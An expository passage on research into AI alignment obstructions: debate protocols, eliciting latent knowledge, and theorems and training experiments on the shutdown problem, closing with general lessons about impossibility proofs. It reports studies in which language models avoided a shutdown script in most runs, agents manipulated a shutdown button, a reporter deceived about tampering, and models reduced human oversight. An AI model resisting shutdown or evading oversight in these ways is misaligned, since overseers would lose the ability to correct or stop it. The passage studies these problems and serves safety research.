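Brown-Cohen and Irving's group therefore assume that Alice has a stable argument. They call a decomposition $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$. In the last example, a 1% chance of error in each subclaim can make the conclusion wrong every time, so $\rho$ is 100.

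By comparison, an argument that most studies of a drug found it effective, when two thirds did, is much more stable because no single study matters much. To overturn the majority, Bob has to cast doubt on a quarter of the favourable studies, which is a sixth of all studies. If he picks that quarter at random, each favourable study has a 25% chance of being wrong and the conclusion is always wrong, so $\rho$ is 4.

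Their theorem has two parts. First, if there are $d$ rounds of splitting, and Alice has a stable argument and can answer every subclaim correctly, she can guarantee herself an average payoff of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$, whatever Bob does. Second, for any strategy Alice uses, some Bob with moderately more computing power can limit her average payoff to about that amount multiplied by the fraction of questions she answers correctly. She therefore does best by answering correctly. The second part doesn't assume stability, so stability matters for getting correct arguments accepted but not for stopping false ones.

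With ten subclaims per round, five rounds and $\rho = 4$, training needs roughly $4^5 = 1{,}024$ debates to get a useful signal. The older kind of debate, with an opponent who picks branches at random, needs about $10^5 = 100{,}000$. But the bound on Bob's size contains a factor of $2^{3q}$ for $q$ subclaims, which is about a billion when $q = 10$, so the theorem is useful only if each claim splits into very few parts.

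### What the theorem leaves unsolved

The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but constructing him as the proof does requires the true answers, so anyone using the protocol would have to find him by training. In an early test, reported in *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained a prover and an estimator on questions about long passages of text, and the debates consistently failed to produce truthful or robust reasoning. They attribute this to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what training can learn. That may be right, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. They started from a model with only a billion parameters, and before training the estimator sometimes failed even to output a valid probability. They also trained the estimator to match a stronger model's answers instead of using the payoff in the theorem.

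Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that the main theorem in an earlier version of their paper had an error, caused by defining stability through conditional probabilities. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, now co-authors, found the error and corrected the definition.

A more basic limitation is that Alice loses with any unstable argument, even a correct one. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) explains that the protocol then returns no answer. Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer made a similar trade-off for consensus by putting agreement ahead of reaching a decision. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) explains that stable arguments exist when there are enough independent pieces of evidence, but leaves open whether most questions have them. Stability is in doubt, for example, for a mathematical proof in which every step must be correct.

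Barnes admired the technical work but wrote in a comment on their post that it shouldn't change people's minds much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She didn't think the protocol solved the examples from 2020. The challenge in those examples was to tell a certain class of honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and one could always avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. Irving agreed with her comment. The protocol is progress on a weaker goal, because a debater gains nothing from a dishonest argument even if no one finds the flaw. The obstruction that Barnes and Christiano suspected may still hold for the original goal.

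### Knowledge without an argument

Debate also needs an argument that people can follow. In Christiano's failure story for debate and amplification, an AI has knowledge but no such argument for it. Training on many videos has searched through a huge number of possible models of the world and found one that predicts the videos well. The model can also predict what happens off screen, such as what code a computer is running. The search was too large to repeat or split into parts, so debaters can't use it to justify the model to a judge. Developers lose something economically valuable if they refuse to trust the model, but if they trust it, the AI may choose a plan in which computers outside the cameras' view take control of the cameras.

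In December 2021 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano had founded that year, posed this as a separate problem in a report called *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In the report's example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault and has learned to predict what the cameras will show. If a thief takes the diamond and tampers with a camera, the picture may still look normal, but the AI's internal state may represent the theft. ARC wanted to train a second model, called a reporter, to read this internal state and truthfully answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. The report presents the search for a training method as a dialogue between a builder, who proposes methods, and a breaker, who looks for counterexamples.

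The simplest proposal is to train the reporter on questions that people can answer themselves. The counterexample is a human simulator, a reporter that works out what someone watching the cameras would believe and gives that as its answer. As long as the people who wrote the training answers were right, it gives exactly the same answers in training as an honest translator, which reports what the predictor knows. Their answers differ only when the cameras mislead people, and then the human simulator answers that the diamond is safe.

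The builder can respond by penalising complicated reporters, in the hope that translating is simpler than simulating a person. But the predictor may represent the world in concepts so different from ours that translating is more complicated than simulating a person, and the penalty would then favour the wrong reporter.

Another proposal, imitative generalisation, changes the predictor instead. It searches only for models that predict the videos well and that people can understand, perhaps with help from AI assistants. In Christiano's failure story for it in *My research methodology*, the model simulates the world atom by atom and could read the video data directly off the simulated atoms. Explaining how the atoms relate to people or diamonds would make the model more complicated without improving its predictions, so the search would leave that explanation out.

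Christiano found that this story contradicts itself, because a computer can't run a detailed simulation of a world that includes the computer. But the AI could use a less detailed model that is still unlike ours, and the same difficulty returns. He concluded that the revised story could probably happen.

### ARC's move to heuristic arguments

Researchers have proved theorems about what goes wrong in the shutdown problem for AI agents, but work on eliciting latent knowledge did not lead to an impossibility theorem. ARC turned instead to a different kind of construction, the heuristic argument. Such an argument estimates a quantity from explicit assumptions that may be unproved, typically by treating two things as independent until someone points out a connection. ARC hoped these arguments could explain why a network behaves as it does, even when a proof is infeasible.

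One intended use is mechanistic anomaly detection. If researchers understood why a model normally gets good results, they might notice when it gets a good result for a different reason. The camera normally shows the diamond because the diamond is there. If tampering produced the same picture, the explanation would be different. Researchers would then not need to train a reporter that translates every concept. But the work is mostly on hold, and *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), ARC's latest account of its research, says that nobody has turned this hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

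The account, which gives one researcher's own point of view, puts more emphasis on the matching sampling principle. The usual way to estimate a network's average output over random inputs is to run it on many of them and average the results. A mechanistic estimator instead works from the network's weights, without relying on the assumption that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. ARC has no exact definition of "mechanistic" beyond this. The principle is a conjecture that, for any architecture and any degree of precision, some mechanistic estimator does at least as well as sampling, averaged over random networks of that architecture.

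The account illustrates the difference by estimating the average score of the whole numbers up to $2^{30}$, where a number scores $+1$ if it has an even number of prime factors and $-1$ if it has an odd number. Suppose we check 1,000 numbers and their scores add up to 40. Sampling gives an estimate of $40/1000 = 0.04$. A mechanistic estimator can instead assume that the scores are balanced and unrelated to one another. The 1,000 known scores then give no information about the others, so the estimate is $40/2^{30}$, or about 0.00000004. Mathematicians have proved that the scores balance out in the long run, but not that they are unrelated.

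ARC has a mechanistic estimator for multilayer perceptrons, a basic type of neural network, that is more efficient than sampling when the weights are random. It passes a statistical description of the inputs from one layer to the next. ARC eventually aims to estimate how often a model would behave catastrophically without waiting for it to do so, then train the model to reduce that estimate.

But trained networks aren't random, so their structure may make the estimator's assumptions badly wrong. ARC conjectures that such an error always has a reason, and that the estimator can be given this reason as advice. ARC doesn't yet know in general how to find or express this advice. It says that it doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example, and that continued failure to find good ones would be "a huge red flag".

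If indistinguishability obfuscation exists, someone could hide a network's structure so well that no efficient analysis of the finished weights would reveal it. ARC accepts that this would make standard mechanistic analysis hopeless in the worst case, so it plans to watch the training process and record each structure as it forms. Like a non-black-box construction in cryptography, this plan relies on extra information, in this case the training history.

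### Can a failure story reject too much?

Critics object that researchers who rely on failure stories can reject proposals that would work in practice. For example, a story might assume that a neural network simulates physics atom by atom, which real networks are unlikely to do. A researcher who rejects every proposal with a conceivable failure may end up considering only strange and complicated ones. Christiano's standard for a story is low. When Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, asked how compelling a story has to be, Christiano answered that he treats it as plausible until someone shows that it isn't.

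He agrees that real networks won't be as simple as those in his stories. But he expects capable ones to contain steps similar to logical deduction or physical modelling, and he doubts that a method that fails on simple kinds of thinking will work on complicated ones. A large, messy model is more likely to have a desirable property in some part, but less likely to have it in every part. He also wants a method that works in the worst case, whatever networks turn out to learn, partly because nobody knows what future AI systems will look like.

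This is a good defence of using failure stories to search for such a method, but it doesn't make them predictions. The story about the cameras shows that human feedback isn't a solution for the worst case, though Christiano was unsure whether or when that failure would happen. Abandoning a practical proposal because of such a story alone would be prematurely pessimistic. Even a unified account of why every algorithm fails in the worst case would leave room for methods that rely on facts about the networks people actually train. Christiano recommended doing theoretical and experimental work in parallel, and thought there might be a 50% chance that theory would produce no big insights.

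Obfuscated arguments may be such a case. In her 2025 comment, Barnes wrote that they might rarely come up in practice, and that her recipe for constructing them might not work for arbitrary claims. The honest debaters in her experiments may also have used poor tactics, since they could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. Irving replied that later experiments on debate and similar methods had been too underpowered to detect the problem.

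## The shutdown problem for AI agents

Christiano wanted to avoid AI systems that resist correction, but had only failure stories about how they might arise. Researchers have proved theorems about the simplest correction, switching the system off. The shutdown problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

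Getting an agent to shut down when its button is pressed is easy if the agent doesn't know about the button or can't reach it. It becomes hard once the agent can interfere, because most goals are easier to achieve by staying on. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *Human Control* (2023) gives a reason for concentrating on shutdown: a system that has shut down is unlikely to resist further corrections.

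### Utility indifference

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues looked for a utility function (a rule that assigns a number to every outcome) that would make an agent behave this way when it maximises expected utility. They also required that any software or new agents the agent builds obey shutdown commands.

"Corrigibility" rejects two simple proposals. The first is to penalize the agent for deceiving people or blocking the shutdown button. An agent that still gains from deception would look for forms of it that the penalty doesn't cover. The paper compares adding the penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. The second proposal is to make the agent uncertain about its goal. An agent that aims to satisfy people but is unsure how may study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it would still resist anyone who tried to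 stop it from drugging people.

They then tried combining two utility functions, one for normal operation and one that rewards shutting down after the shutdown button is pressed. Suppose that finishing a task is worth 10, shutting down on request is worth 2, and the chance of a press is 50%. An agent that leaves the button alone has an expected utility of 6. If it can give up 1 unit of the task's value to cut the chance of a press to 10%, its expected utility rises to $0.9 \times 9 + 0.1 \times 2 = 8.3$, so it interferes. If shutting down is worth 20 instead, leaving the button alone has an expected utility of 15, but giving up 1 unit of the task's value to raise the chance of a press to 90% increases that to 18.9. The agent might then do something harmful to make people switch it off.

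Setting both values to 10 would solve this example, but the values change as the agent learns more. An agent that wins the lottery, for instance, suddenly has more to lose from a shutdown. Utility indifference, a technique that Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had proposed for an AI guarded by a person with a detonator, adjusts the payment automatically. If $U_N$ is the normal utility and $U_S$ the shutdown utility, then after a press the agent gets $U_S$ plus a compensating term that depends on its earlier action $a$:

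$$f(a) = E[U_N \mid \text{no press}; a] - E[U_S \mid \text{press}; a].$$

In the first example, the term for leaving the button alone is $10 - 2 = 8$, so the agent gets 10 with or without a press. If it interferes, it gets 9 either way, so it leaves the button alone. Soares and colleagues proved that such an agent shuts down after a press and never gives up anything just to make a press more or less likely. Before a press, it acts as if it were certain that nobody will press the button.

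That last property causes two failures. Suppose the agent writes software for heavy machinery, and including code that stops the machines on a shutdown command would lower its normal utility from 10 to 9. Without that code, a shutdown would be disastrous, with a shutdown utility of −1,000. But the compensating term would rise to $10 - (-1000) = 1010$, so the agent would still get 10 after a press, rather than 9. It therefore leaves the code out, and would do so however great the damage.

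The second failure involves a coin toss worth 10 if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. An agent that only watches expects 5. Suppose it builds an arm that presses the button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the expected normal utility given no press is 10. The compensating term raises the utility when the button is pressed to 10 as well, so the agent builds the arm. More realistically, an agent that can't reach its button might commit itself to destructive acts after bad news so that people will switch it off.

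Soares and colleagues thought a different way of calculating the compensation might prevent the second failure. The first failure seemed harder to fix, because the method works by compensating the agent for lost utility. They suggested that perhaps no simple combination of the two utility functions would work, but didn't prove it.

Other researchers kept trying to construct a solution. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2019) designed a safety layer for utility maximisers and proved in a detailed model that it works in a large set of "non-hostile universes", which excludes universes with forces strong enough to break the layer. In *Shutdown seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) dropped the requirement that the agent not seek shutdown. They proposed giving the agent the goal of being shut down and having it do useful work to achieve that goal, so that an agent that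 escaped control would switch itself off. They accept that the agent may try to manipulate people into pressing the shutdown button, but argue that this problem is less serious than it looks.

### From failed designs to theorems

The 2015 results concern agents that maximise expected utility. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asked which more basic features of an agent's preferences lead it to manipulate the button. Here, an agent "prefers" one option to another if it acts as though it does, whatever goes on inside it.

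In his First Theorem, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. Its choice affects only the probability of a press. The theorem has six premises:

- The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- It thinks at least one step ahead.
- It doesn't care in itself whether it has tried to manipulate the button.
- If it is indifferent between two outcomes, it doesn't mind shifting probability from one to the other.
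- Its preferences are transitive, so if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- It prefers a higher chance of whichever outcome it prefers.

An agent that meets these conditions will reliably try to prevent a button press if it prefers what it expects without one, and will try to cause a press if it prefers what it expects after one. The proof treats each action as a gamble between the same two outcomes. Suppose the chance of a press is 50% if the agent leaves the button alone, 10% if it tries to prevent a press and 90% if it tries to cause one. Since the agent doesn't mind manipulating the button, only these chances matter, so it picks the action that makes its preferred outcome most likely.

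The theorem doesn't apply to an agent with no preference between the two outcomes. The Second Theorem shows why such cases are rare if preferences are also complete, meaning that for any two options the agent either prefers one or considers them exactly equally good. Suppose the agent has no preference between a short trajectory $X$ and a long trajectory $Y$, where a trajectory is a possible life of the agent from start to shutdown. By completeness, it considers them equally good. If it prefers some third trajectory to $Y$, then by transitivity it also prefers that one to $X$. The same holds with $X$ and $Y$ swapped, so even the smallest improvement to either trajectory makes the agent prefer it to the other.

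Thornley gives the example of an agent that discovers facts. Its life can be short or long, and in either case it discovers between zero and five facts. Between lives of the same length, it prefers the one with more facts. A short life can be paired with a long one in 36 ways. Each short life can be exactly as good as at most one long life, so the agent can lack a preference between the two lives in at most six pairs. In the other 30 or more, it has a reason to prevent or cause a shutdown.

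The Third Theorem shows that an agent patient enough to be useful will sometimes give up something it values to interfere with its shutdown. Suppose the agent would rather discover 101 facts in the second step than 50 in the first. Suppose also that, once it has 50 facts, it doesn't care whether it shuts down immediately or after a second step in which it discovers nothing. Then it prefers discovering 101 facts in the second step to discovering 50 in the first and shutting down. It will therefore give up the 50 facts if that prevents the early shutdown, and a more patient agent will give up more.

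### Whether real agents meet the premises

To avoid the conclusions of all three theorems, an agent must violate at least one premise of each, so Thornley uses the premises as a checklist for designers. An agent that can't think one step ahead, or doesn't want better chances of getting what it prefers, would be of little use. Utility indifference violates the first premise on the list, because its compensation depends on which options are available, but it has the failures described above.

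The most natural premise to violate is the third, by training the agent to dislike manipulating its button. Thornley doubts that anyone could be sure the training had worked. The agent could prevent a press in many ways, such as blocking the button, building a decoy or misleading the person who would press it, and training against some of these may not teach it to avoid the rest. Its dislike may also be too weak to outweigh an unusually good opportunity.

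Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the First Theorem leaves out the person asking for the shutdown. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. An agent may similarly prefer to keep running and still comply with a request to stop. The request is evidence that continuing would be harmful, and an agent that cares about people's wishes will mind defying them. Thorstad concludes that the theorem doesn't show that it is difficult to stop an agent from causing a catastrophe, unless we also assume the agent is badly mistaken about human wishes or cares little about them.

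This objection is good against using the theorem as a prediction but weaker against using it as a design tool, because the shutdown button is meant as a safeguard in case training has produced an agent with the wrong goals. The agent that drugs people to satisfy them would have no reason to respond to their protests the way Thorstad's dog responds to an order.

Thorstad has a stronger case against a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár. They consider an agent in a situation it never met in training, where it can shut down or keep going. If the agent cares enough about the future, any reward function that would make it shut down there can be turned into one that makes it stay on, by swapping the reward for being off with the reward for some state it can keep returning to. Both functions fit the training equally well, and with many such states, most of the functions that fit make the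 agent stay on. But this makes resistance likely only if training is equally likely to produce any function that fits, and real networks generalise from similar cases. As Thorstad says, a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one just because it never met one in training.

Experiments with language models don't settle whether the premises hold either. Thorstad describes a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a shutdown script. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided the shutdown in 88–95% of runs. Telling the models to comply with shutdown requests reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the models were told that shutdown took priority over every other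 instruction. In a follow-up at Google DeepMind, researchers also explained how to comply, and three leading models stopped resisting. Much of the resistance may therefore have come from a conflict with the instruction to finish the problems.

### Dropping completeness

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes agents whose preferences violate completeness. They would satisfy a condition he calls Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. The agent may prefer one trajectory to another of the same length, but it has no preference between trajectories of different lengths, however good or bad either is. It would choose between those at random, much as Ben-Or got around the consensus theorem by letting processes toss coins.

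Such gaps in preferences are familiar. Someone may have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and none between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet prefer mint with chips to plain mint. If they found pistachio exactly as good as both kinds of mint, they would have to find the two mints equally good. Thornley takes "no preference" between two options to mean that the agent chooses between them at random.

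In practice, most actions only change how likely each length of life is. Thornley proves that POST and some further conditions imply a rule he calls Neutrality+. Roughly, the agent maximises expected utility but ignores how likely each length is. Suppose an agent can work normally, which is worth 4 if its life is short and 10 if it is long. It can also resist shutdown, which lowers these values to 3 and 9 but cuts the chance of a short life from 50% to 10%. An ordinary expected utility maximiser compares $0.5 \times 4 + 0.5 \times 10 = 7$ with $0.1 \times 3 + 0.9 \times 9 = 8.4$ and resists. An agent that follows Neutrality+ leaves out the probabilities, compares $4 + 10 = 14$ with $3 + 9 = 12$, and works normally. The rule covers choices between options that leave the same lengths possible, even if some are very unlikely.

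One objection is that incomplete preferences let others exploit the agent. Someone who holds mint with chips might swap it for pistachio, then swap the pistachio for plain mint, and end up with something worse than they started with. A capable agent might notice this risk and complete its own preferences. Thornley replies that the agent can avoid the loss by making a plan and sticking to it. Some philosophers consider this irrational because the agent's choices then depend on the past, but he points out that a designer only needs this behavior to be possible.

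### Training agents to be neutral

Training such an agent requires rewarding it for varying how long it runs, without letting it follow a fixed pattern. Thornley and his co-authors first tried this with simple agents in a single gridworld, a small grid in which an agent moves from cell to cell. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to neural networks and tested them in gridworlds that weren't used in training.

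Their agents collect coins before a fixed shutdown time, which they can delay by stepping on a button. Each agent goes through the same gridworld 32 times and can't remember earlier runs. In run $i$, the reward for a coin of value $c$ is

$$\lambda^{\,a-(i-1)/k}\,\frac{c}{m},$$

where $a$ counts the earlier runs in which it chose the same length, $k$ is the number of possible lengths, and $m$ is the greatest total value it could collect at that length. Let $\lambda = 0.9$ and $k = 2$, and suppose the agent chose the longer life in all of its first four runs. In the fifth, the factor in front is $0.9^2 = 0.81$ for another long life and $0.9^{-2} \approx 1.23$ for a short one. An agent with a memory could alternate. Without one, the best it can do is to choose each length with probability one half and collect as much as possible at either length.

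Cullen and colleagues trained agents on 976 gridworlds of up to five by five cells and tested them on 200 others. They measured usefulness as the share of the available coin value an agent collects at the length it chose, and neutrality on a scale where 1 means choosing both lengths equally often. Usefulness was about 0.74 under the new reward with both of the standard training algorithms they used, compared with 0.67 and 0.64 under an ordinary reward. Neutrality was 0.75 and 0.77 under the new reward and 0 under the ordinary one. The agents trained with the new reward still favoured one length, since a neutrality of 0.75 corresponds to choosing it about 79% of the time. The gain in usefulness surprised the researchers, who suspect that choosing at random kept the agents from overfitting to the training gridworlds.

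They also trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, on 400 multiple-choice descriptions of similar situations. On 1,000 new descriptions with larger coin values, the model always took the best coin for the length it chose, and its neutrality was 0.97. This only modestly tests generalisation, since the new questions had the same form as the old ones.

Another test used 100 questions in which the model could gain more by influencing a human overseer and reducing oversight. A model trained with the ordinary reward did so 91% of the time, compared with 47% for one trained with the new reward. The reduction is large, but an agent that undermines its oversight in almost half of all cases isn't safe. Random choice would produce roughly the same rate, and POST requires only random choice when each option leads to a definite length. Neutrality+ is supposed to provide the protection when outcomes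 are uncertain, but Cullen and colleagues leave that for future experiments.

### The cost of neutrality

Thorstad argues that POST makes agents much less useful. Suppose a gridworld episode lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button, and the agent needs the extra time to collect both coins. An ordinary agent learns to press the button, but a neutral agent presses it only half the time. Adding more coins that can be reached only in the longer episode doesn't change how often the neutral agent presses the button, so there is no limit to how much it can lose. The usefulness score doesn't reflect this loss because it measures each agent only against the best result for the length it chose.

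Cullen and colleagues acknowledge the difference. They reply that an agent that always collected the most coins would have to prefer the longer life, and that this kind of preference leads to shutdown resistance. Thornley adds that an agent following Neutrality+ would behave much like a person who was certain that nothing they did could affect their chance of dying, and such a person could still do useful work. The loss in usefulness therefore depends on how often a task requires the agent to prolong its own operation, which nobody has measured.

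It is also unclear whether POST is easier to train reliably than the aversion to button manipulation that Thornley distrusts. He expects it to be, because trainers can observe the length of a trajectory and so reward it accurately, while "manipulation" has no simple definition. But POST covers less than the 2015 requirements, since it doesn't make an agent repair its button or build other agents that shut down on request.

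### Ranking safety above the task

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also argues for incomplete preferences. Non-Archimedean utilities rank some goods so high that no amount of a lower-ranked good can make up for losing them. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, builds an agent around a similar ranking.

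He starts with an impossibility result. Suppose an agent can shut down and earn nothing from then on, or tamper with its reward so that it permanently earns more than twice the normal maximum. Suppose also that its reward function wrongly gives positive scores to some catastrophes. Then no agent that maximises a single stream of rewards can meet all five of the 2015 requirements in every environment of this kind. The result depends largely on these premises, which make shutting down worth less than either tampering or a catastrophe.

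Nayebi then gives the agent five separate scores, in descending order of weight:

1. deferring to a human
2. keeping the off switch usable
3. telling the truth
4. avoiding side effects that close off later options
5. doing the task

In the one-round version, the agent can act immediately and disable its switch, wait for a human to approve the action, or switch itself off. Waiting scores 1 for deference, and the other two options score −1. Suppose the weights are 43 for deference, 22 for truth, 21 for side effects and 1 for the task, and the task's value lies between −10 and 10. Waiting then adds $2 \times 43 = 86$ to the weighted score for deference compared with either alternative. The most the agent could gain on truth, side effects and the task by not waiting is $44 + 21 + 20 = 85$. It can't gain anything on the switch, because waiting leaves it usable. Nayebi proves that with suitable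 weights, the best policy always waits, keeps the switch usable and tells the truth, and only then pursues the task.

Nayebi's agent avoids the impossibility result because it violates Thornley's premise that an agent doesn't care whether it manipulates its button. The agent gets credit for waiting, whatever happens next, and the one-round game has no way to tamper with the reward. Using five scores doesn't by itself avoid the result, since their weighted total is still a single number. The weights deal with Thornley's worry that an aversion to manipulation might be too weak. His other worry remains, that the aversion might not cover every kind of manipulation, because a real agent would have to learn the scores. Nayebi proves that small errors in learning and planning lead to only a small probability of violating the safety conditions, and extends this to agents that act over many steps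 and create other agents. But the one-round proof assumes that the learned total is nearly right for every possible history, and he acknowledges that getting training to generalise this well is the main problem left.

A corrigible agent can also do harm. Nayebi shows that an agent can meet the one-round requirements and still leave people worse off on average. To rule this out for his own agent, he assumes the human always switches the agent off when continuing looks worse than stopping, and that shutting down isn't harmful on average.

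Nayebi's last negative result is that no algorithm can decide, for every agent an attacker has modified, whether it will ever violate corrigibility. He derives this from Turing's theorem on the halting problem. A modified agent could run any given program and disable its off switch if the program halts, so an algorithm that could always predict whether the switch stays usable could also predict whether any program halts. This rules out a universal test, but it does not rule out building a particular agent that is provably safe. Nayebi also shows that a randomised algorithm can check an agent's safety over a limited number of steps in polynomial time.

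## Signs of an obstruction and the costs of misreading them

Gentry's encryption scheme and Thornley's shutdown theorems both followed years of failed designs, and in both cases the failures had something in common. Yet one search ended in a construction, and the other in proofs that a large class of agents will interfere with the shutdown button. Other searches divide in the same way:

| Case | What failed | What the failures shared | Theorem or barrier | Later construction |
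|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quintic equation | General formulas in radicals | Auxiliary equations of higher degree than the quintic | No general formula in radicals exists | None in radicals |
| Consensus with one crash | Deterministic asynchronous protocols | A moment when one slow process can hold up the rest | No such protocol always reaches a decision | Protocols that toss coins or rely on an eventual limit on delays |
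| Mutual exclusion without lockout | Proofs that $n$ values are necessary | An overlooked process could reveal itself at its next step | About $n/2$ values are necessary, under a technical assumption | An algorithm with about $n/2$ values |
| Travelling salesman | Swart's linear programs | Polynomial size and symmetry | The TSP polytope has no small extended formulation | None |
| Key agreement from one-way functions | Attempts to construct it | Black-box use of the function | No fully black-box construction exists | None from one-way functions alone |
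| P versus NP | Proofs that they differ | Methods that relativise, algebrise or are natural | Three barriers, one of them conditional | A weaker lower bound that avoids all three |
| Tree Evaluation | Proofs that it needs $h \log k$ bits | They covered only restricted programs | Lower bounds for those programs | An algorithm that needs much less memory |
| Fully homomorphic encryption | Schemes for unlimited computation | Only some operations worked, or noise or ciphertexts grew | Attacks on deterministic schemes | Gentry's scheme of 2009 |
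| Program obfuscation | Early candidates | Reliance on insecure multilinear maps | Virtual black-box obfuscation of all programs is impossible | Indistinguishability obfuscation, under three assumptions |
| AI debate | Rules against obfuscated arguments | Judges couldn't tell these from honest arguments | None that covers all debate protocols | A protocol for stable arguments |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | Ways to train an honest reporter | A human simulator gives the same answers in training | None | None |
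| Shutdown problem | Combinations of two utility functions | Incentives to affect the button, or indifference to what follows a press | Agents that meet certain conditions interfere with the button | Partly neutral agents in small tests |

The failures had a common feature in every case, so finding one doesn't distinguish an obstruction from a construction that nobody has found yet. A more useful question is whether any construction that meets the requirement must have this feature or whether the builders introduced it themselves.

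### Signs of an obstruction

If attempts always fail at the same step, the difficulty probably lies there. In asynchronous consensus, the requirement forces every deterministic protocol to have a moment when one slow process can hold up the rest. In homomorphic encryption, noise grew in several schemes, but the requirement did not prevent a scheme from removing it along the way, as bootstrapping does.

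A flaw that reappears after each repair suggests that the repairs aren't removing its cause. Swart's programs stayed symmetric and polynomial in size through every revision, so none of the repairs could have worked. Cryptographers also kept finding flaws in multilinear maps after repairing them, but they eventually achieved indistinguishability obfuscation by relying less on the maps. Failed repairs are good evidence against the design under repair, but weak evidence against designs without the faulty part.

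Failures that persist after a change of method seem more informative, because different methods are less likely to share a mistake. Obfuscated arguments, for example, are a problem for iterated amplification as well as debate. But many of the homomorphic encryption schemes before 2009 shared a strategy even though they drew on quite different mathematics: they tried to make the operations themselves work indefinitely. So it matters whether a new method changes the step that failed or only the mathematics around it.

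The smallest instance is worth examining early, because a failure there is often easy to understand completely. Lynch gives an example from Byzantine agreement, in which faulty processes may send conflicting messages. The working processes must all decide on the same value, and if they all start with the same value, they must decide on it. Suppose that three processes $p$, $q$ and $r$ could do this despite one fault. Lynch, Fischer and Michael Merritt make two copies of each process and connect them in a ring in the order $p_0, q_0, r_0, p_1, q_1, r_1$. Each copy starts with the value in its subscript.

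1. $p_0$ and $q_0$ receive the same messages as they would in a group of three in which $r$ is faulty and tells each of them something different. Both start with 0, so they must decide 0.
2. For the same reason, with $p$ as the faulty process, $q_1$ and $r_1$ must decide 1.
3. $r_1$ and $p_0$ are neighbours in the ring. They receive the same messages as if $q$ were faulty, so they must agree with each other. But $r_1$ has decided 1 and $p_0$ has decided 0.

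This obstruction also prevents groups of $3t$ processes from reaching agreement if $t$ of them may be faulty. A similar argument with a longer ring shows that three processes can't keep their clocks synchronised if one may be faulty.

Small cases can mislead. Cremers and Hibbard found that two processes need a shared variable with three values to take turns fairly. For $n$ processes, the no-lockout algorithm needs only about half of the $n+1$ values that this result might suggest. Success in small cases can be just as misleading, as when Swart and Gismondi found no fractional solutions in the programs they could run.

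When a construction would imply something that researchers think is false, how much this counts against the construction depends on their reasons for thinking so. Swart's program would have implied that P equals NP, which would give fast algorithms for many problems that people have studied separately without finding one. The low-memory algorithm for Tree Evaluation contradicted a belief about time and memory that was apparently based on little more than the lack of progress since 1975. An implication that is only hard to prove, such as that P differs from NP, isn't evidence of an obstruction.

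The most useful sign is a reason for the failure that doesn't depend on the particular construction. Lynch writes that such a reason may generalise to all algorithms, and her work on mutual exclusion gives a simple example. Suppose processes share one variable that they can read or write, but not both in a single step. A process must write something before it takes the resource, because otherwise the others can't detect that the resource is in use. But writing erases the variable's previous value, including any notice from another process. This reasoning applies to every algorithm, and Lynch and her colleagues turned it into a proof that one such variable is never enough, however many values it can hold, and that $n$ processes need at least $n$ variables.

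A reason can sound general and still be wrong. The argument that Tree Evaluation needs separate memory for each child's value isn't about any particular algorithm, but it relies on the assumption that memory already in use can't help with another computation. The advantage of a general reason is that one can try to prove it, and the attempt may expose such an assumption.

### Signs that a construction may exist

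Failed attempts that all share an assumption are weak evidence against constructions that drop it. Consensus became possible when processes could toss coins, and identity-based encryption became possible when cryptographers used the code of the encryption algorithm. But dropping an assumption doesn't always help. Linear programs for some matching problems can be much smaller if they don't have to be symmetric, but those for the travelling salesman problem are still exponentially large.

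Another good sign is that the definition requires more than its users need. Lynch expects most system developers to keep trying even after someone has proved their goal impossible. She doesn't think they are necessarily being obstinate, because they may be able to settle for a system that works with sufficiently high probability. She also notes that papers with both kinds of result often define the "same" problem twice, with strict requirements for the algorithm and weak ones for the impossibility proof, to make both results as strong as possible. The impossibility proof applies to developers too, unless they can accept even less than the weak version requires.

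When an impossibility proof keeps failing at the same point, that point may show how to build what the proof was meant to rule out. Merkle's key agreement protocol and the mutual exclusion algorithm of Lynch's group both came from such failures. But the result may also be true and the proof merely incomplete, like Ruffini's proof, which had a gap that Abel later closed. One can test a gap by trying to build something with the property the proof can't exclude. If that also fails, the reason may help to complete the proof.

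### The costs of giving up too early

Premature pessimism can delay work by years. Merkle's paper on key agreement, for example, appeared four years after he had the idea. Pessimism can also lead people to abandon weaker goals that are still achievable, as might have happened after the 2001 theorem on obfuscation. A correct theorem can contribute to this pessimism if people remember it as broader than it is, as happened with the theorem on consensus.

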